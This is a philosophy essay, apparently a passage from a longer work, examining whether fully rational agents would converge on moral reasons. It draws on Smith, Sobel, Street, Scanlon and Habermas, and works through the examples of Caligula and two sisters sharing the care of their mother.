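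Two people can want the same thing in two senses. Suppose Ana and her sister are sharing a cake. If both want Ana to have the larger slice, they want the same outcome. If each wants the larger slice for herself, they want different outcomes, but their desires have the same content from the first-person point of view. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, takes Smith to mean first-person agreement.

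Differences in taste don't refute Smith. He prefers beer to wine, but he can agree that if he preferred wine, he would have a reason to go to a wine bar. He treats the preference as part of a person's circumstances, so fully rational agents could all want the same thing for themselves in any given set of circumstances.

Sobel replies that this won't work for what Gibbard calls ideals. Someone who dislikes spinach is usually happy to eat it if he comes to like it, but someone who opposes cruelty wants not to be cruel even if he comes to enjoy it. So rational agents would have to agree about which of their preferences are only tastes and have the same ideals. Some ideals are personal. A person might want to always dress fashionably, even if she stopped caring about fashion, without thinking that reason requires other people to do the same. Caligula could have torture as an ideal, and want to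 go on torturing people even if he stopped enjoying it.

Smith's claim also implies that if even one possible fully rational agent wanted something different from the rest, nobody would have any reason to avoid pain or to choose an ice cream they like over one they find disgusting. Sobel finds this impossible to take seriously. Smith could require convergence only for the particular reason in question, but Sobel thinks liking chocolate is enough to give someone a reason to choose it, whatever other rational agents want.

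*The Intellectually Modest Criminal* discusses the philosopher Gilbert Harman's example of a successful criminal who sees no requirement to avoid harming people outside his organisation. If he can be fully rational, then on Smith's account we should doubt that there are any moral facts at all, whereas on Street's view he would merely be exempt from morality.

Smith's evidence for convergence was that moral argument tends to produce agreement. Sobel answers that much of the agreement in history came from force, religious authority or a shared upbringing, so Smith would need cases in which good arguments led people from radically different cultures to agree. Treating even universal agreement among living people as enough would be reasoning "as if we could make ourselves right by killing dissenters". In *Converging on values*, Hubin (1999) is also pessimistic about convergence.

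Smith now accepts that his original argument fails. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each consider the other's arguments carefully and try to make their own beliefs and desires fit together. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist. If ideal reasoners converge, at least one of the two is not an ideal reasoner, but Smith can't say which. He can't pick out the better reasoner as the one who started from true premises about what is desirable, because on his theory what is desirable depends on what ideal reasoners would agree to want.

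Some kinds of thing come with a standard for being good of that kind. A good parasite, for example, successfully gets its nourishment from a host. In his new argument, Smith claims that agents come with such a standard too, and he tries to derive from it the concern for everyone's agency that distinguishes his recent ideal adviser.

Caligula meets much of the standard for being a good agent, because he is well informed and gets what he wants. He may need to protect his own future ability to torture people. Smith has to assume that Caligula's concern for his own agency extends to his victims' agency, much as Korsgaard's argument moves from Ana's humanity to other people's. Smith also has to assume that the standard for being a good agent determines what Caligula has reason to do, although the standard for being a good parasite gives nobody a reason to live off a host.

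### Adding impartiality

A constructivist could avoid these difficulties by counting only the conclusions of impartial deliberators. Caligula isn't impartial between himself and his victims, so his conclusion wouldn't count. What he should do would depend on what an impartial replacement for him would decide.

Replacing Caligula with an impartial deliberator brings back the ideal observer. The replacement's impartiality matters even if nothing Caligula values requires it, and he has no more connection with the replacement than with Firth's observer. Korsgaard and Smith avoid this objection only if they can derive impartiality from something Caligula can't give up. If they simply add it, they get agreement by substituting someone else's deliberation for his.

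Impartiality alone wouldn't guarantee the right verdict. A version of Caligula who wanted to maximise everyone's suffering, including his own, would favour nobody and still torture people. To exclude him, the theorist has to add sympathy or ordinary human feelings, as Firth did by making his observer an otherwise normal human being. Even that may not be enough for agreement, since Shinger and Shcanlon could both be impartial and sympathetic and still disagree.

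In more recent work, Street herself has explored a universal point of view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she suggests that ethics could be objective if every agent faced the same problem and morality were the best solution to it. The shared problem is that we become attached to things we are bound to lose. Drawing on Buddhism, Street considers an ethics of compassion in which people identify with pure awareness rather than any particular point of view.

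Pure awareness sounds rather like Firth's observer, but its authority comes from solving a problem that agents already have. In this respect it resembles Ana's wise friend, whose advice matters because Ana values it. Caligula has the problem too, since he can't torture people for ever, but he might prefer to enjoy himself while he can and accept the loss. Street has to assume that compassion would be a better solution for him, by standards he accepts.

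### When the deliberators have to agree

People usually share more than the bare ability to reason. Walden gives the example of Igor, who grew up in a culture of honour and thinks he has to challenge anyone who insults him to a duel. Duelling isn't strictly necessary to keep his honour, because he might persuade his neighbours that it is barbaric, so Street's means-end rule doesn't give him a reason to issue the challenge. Walden thinks Igor does have a reason, because the habits of thought he absorbed from his society rule out the alternatives and help to determine what follows from his values.

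A society that teaches its members to take promises seriously could give them reasons in the same way. They could then share many reasons, even if rational agents don't share many just by being rational. But habits taught this way support duelling as readily as keeping promises, and Walden admits that professional burglars can train themselves out of the habits that support morality.

Onora O'Neill, a Kantian, holds that people can reason with each other only if they offer one another principles that everyone could follow. A group can't coherently adopt a principle that destroys the agency of some of its members. This counts against torture as a principle for everyone, but Caligula may not want to offer his victims a principle.

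Scanlon and Habermas both test what is right by whether people could agree on it. Scanlon asks whether anyone could reasonably reject the principles that permit an act. Habermas holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a discussion that takes account of its consequences for each of them. He thinks people have to hold such discussions, and that one person thinking alone can't replace them.

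If any refusal counted, Caligula could veto a ban on torture. Scanlon can say that Caligula's refusal is unreasonable because the victims have a much stronger objection to being tortured than he has to stopping. Habermas can say that Caligula isn't treating the others as equal participants. Both answers protect the ban, but Caligula may not accept the standards they rely on.

This isn't a serious problem for Scanlon, who thinks that not all truths about reasons are constructed and so doesn't have to derive Caligula's reasons from his values. It would be a problem for a thoroughgoing constructivist who gave the same answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lenman excludes Caligula from a community of people who deliberate together, and regards his failure as political rather than as a defect in his reflection. Lenman's answer is more candid than calling Caligula incoherent,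 but it gives up the claim that Caligula has made an error by his own standards.

### Two sisters with reasonable complaints

Suppose Ana and her sister are the only people who can look after their mother for a year. To do this, Ana would have to give up the memoir, and her sister would have to give up a place at college. They could do six months each, but half a year free would be of little use to either of them. The numbers measure how much each would lose.

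| Arrangement | Ana's loss | Her sister's loss | Total loss | Larger individual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana does the whole year | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Her sister does the whole year | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| They do six months each | 5 | 4 | 9 | 5 |

Every arrangement gives someone a complaint. If a complaint were enough to make rejection reasonable, someone could reasonably reject each one, and on Scanlon's test the sisters would act wrongly whatever they did. So we have to compare complaints, which Scanlon's theory usually does one person at a time, without adding them up. Ana's sister can object to doing the whole year because her burden would be 6, whereas neither sister's burden would exceed 5 if they shared. On this comparison, they should share.

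An observer who felt both sisters' losses as its own might prefer the arrangement with the smallest total loss, and so approve of Ana's sister doing the whole year. Rawls criticised the idea of a sympathetic spectator on these grounds. One person can sensibly accept a loss to avoid a larger one of their own, but Ana's sister would lose her place at college so that Ana could finish the book.

This difference comes from how we combine the losses, not from the number of deliberators. Firth didn't require his observer to add losses. An observer who disapproved most strongly of whichever arrangement imposed the largest loss on one person would also approve of sharing. One person who knew both sisters' losses could also apply Scanlon's test without consulting either of them.

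Mutual justification could still explain the verdict differently. If Ana leaves her sister to do the whole year, Scanlon can say that Ana has wronged her sister by doing something she can't justify to her. An observer's disapproval doesn't by itself show who has a special right to complain, although the observer might disapprove because it recognised the sister's right. In that case, the sister's claim explains the disapproval, and the explanation doesn't need the observer. We can then raise Blackburn's question about inequality again, by asking whether the losses alone explain why sharing is right. Scanlon needs to maintain that being able to justify ourselves to one another is part of what rightness is.

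Actual agreement can release someone from a claim or create a new duty, which neither an observer nor an imagined agreement can do. Ana's sister might want the time with their mother and tell Ana to go and write her book. She would be giving up her own claim, and an observer could approve of this but couldn't do it for her. Or, if the sisters decide to share, the table doesn't determine who should go first. Once they agree that Ana will start in January, she has a new duty to turn up then.

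This supports Habermas's insistence on real discussion. But Ana's sister might agree to do the whole year only because Ana is older and has always got her way. To discount that agreement, Habermas has to ask what the sisters would accept if neither could pressure the other. He then appeals to a response under ideal conditions, as Firth did, although the people responding are still Ana and her sister, each speaking for herself.
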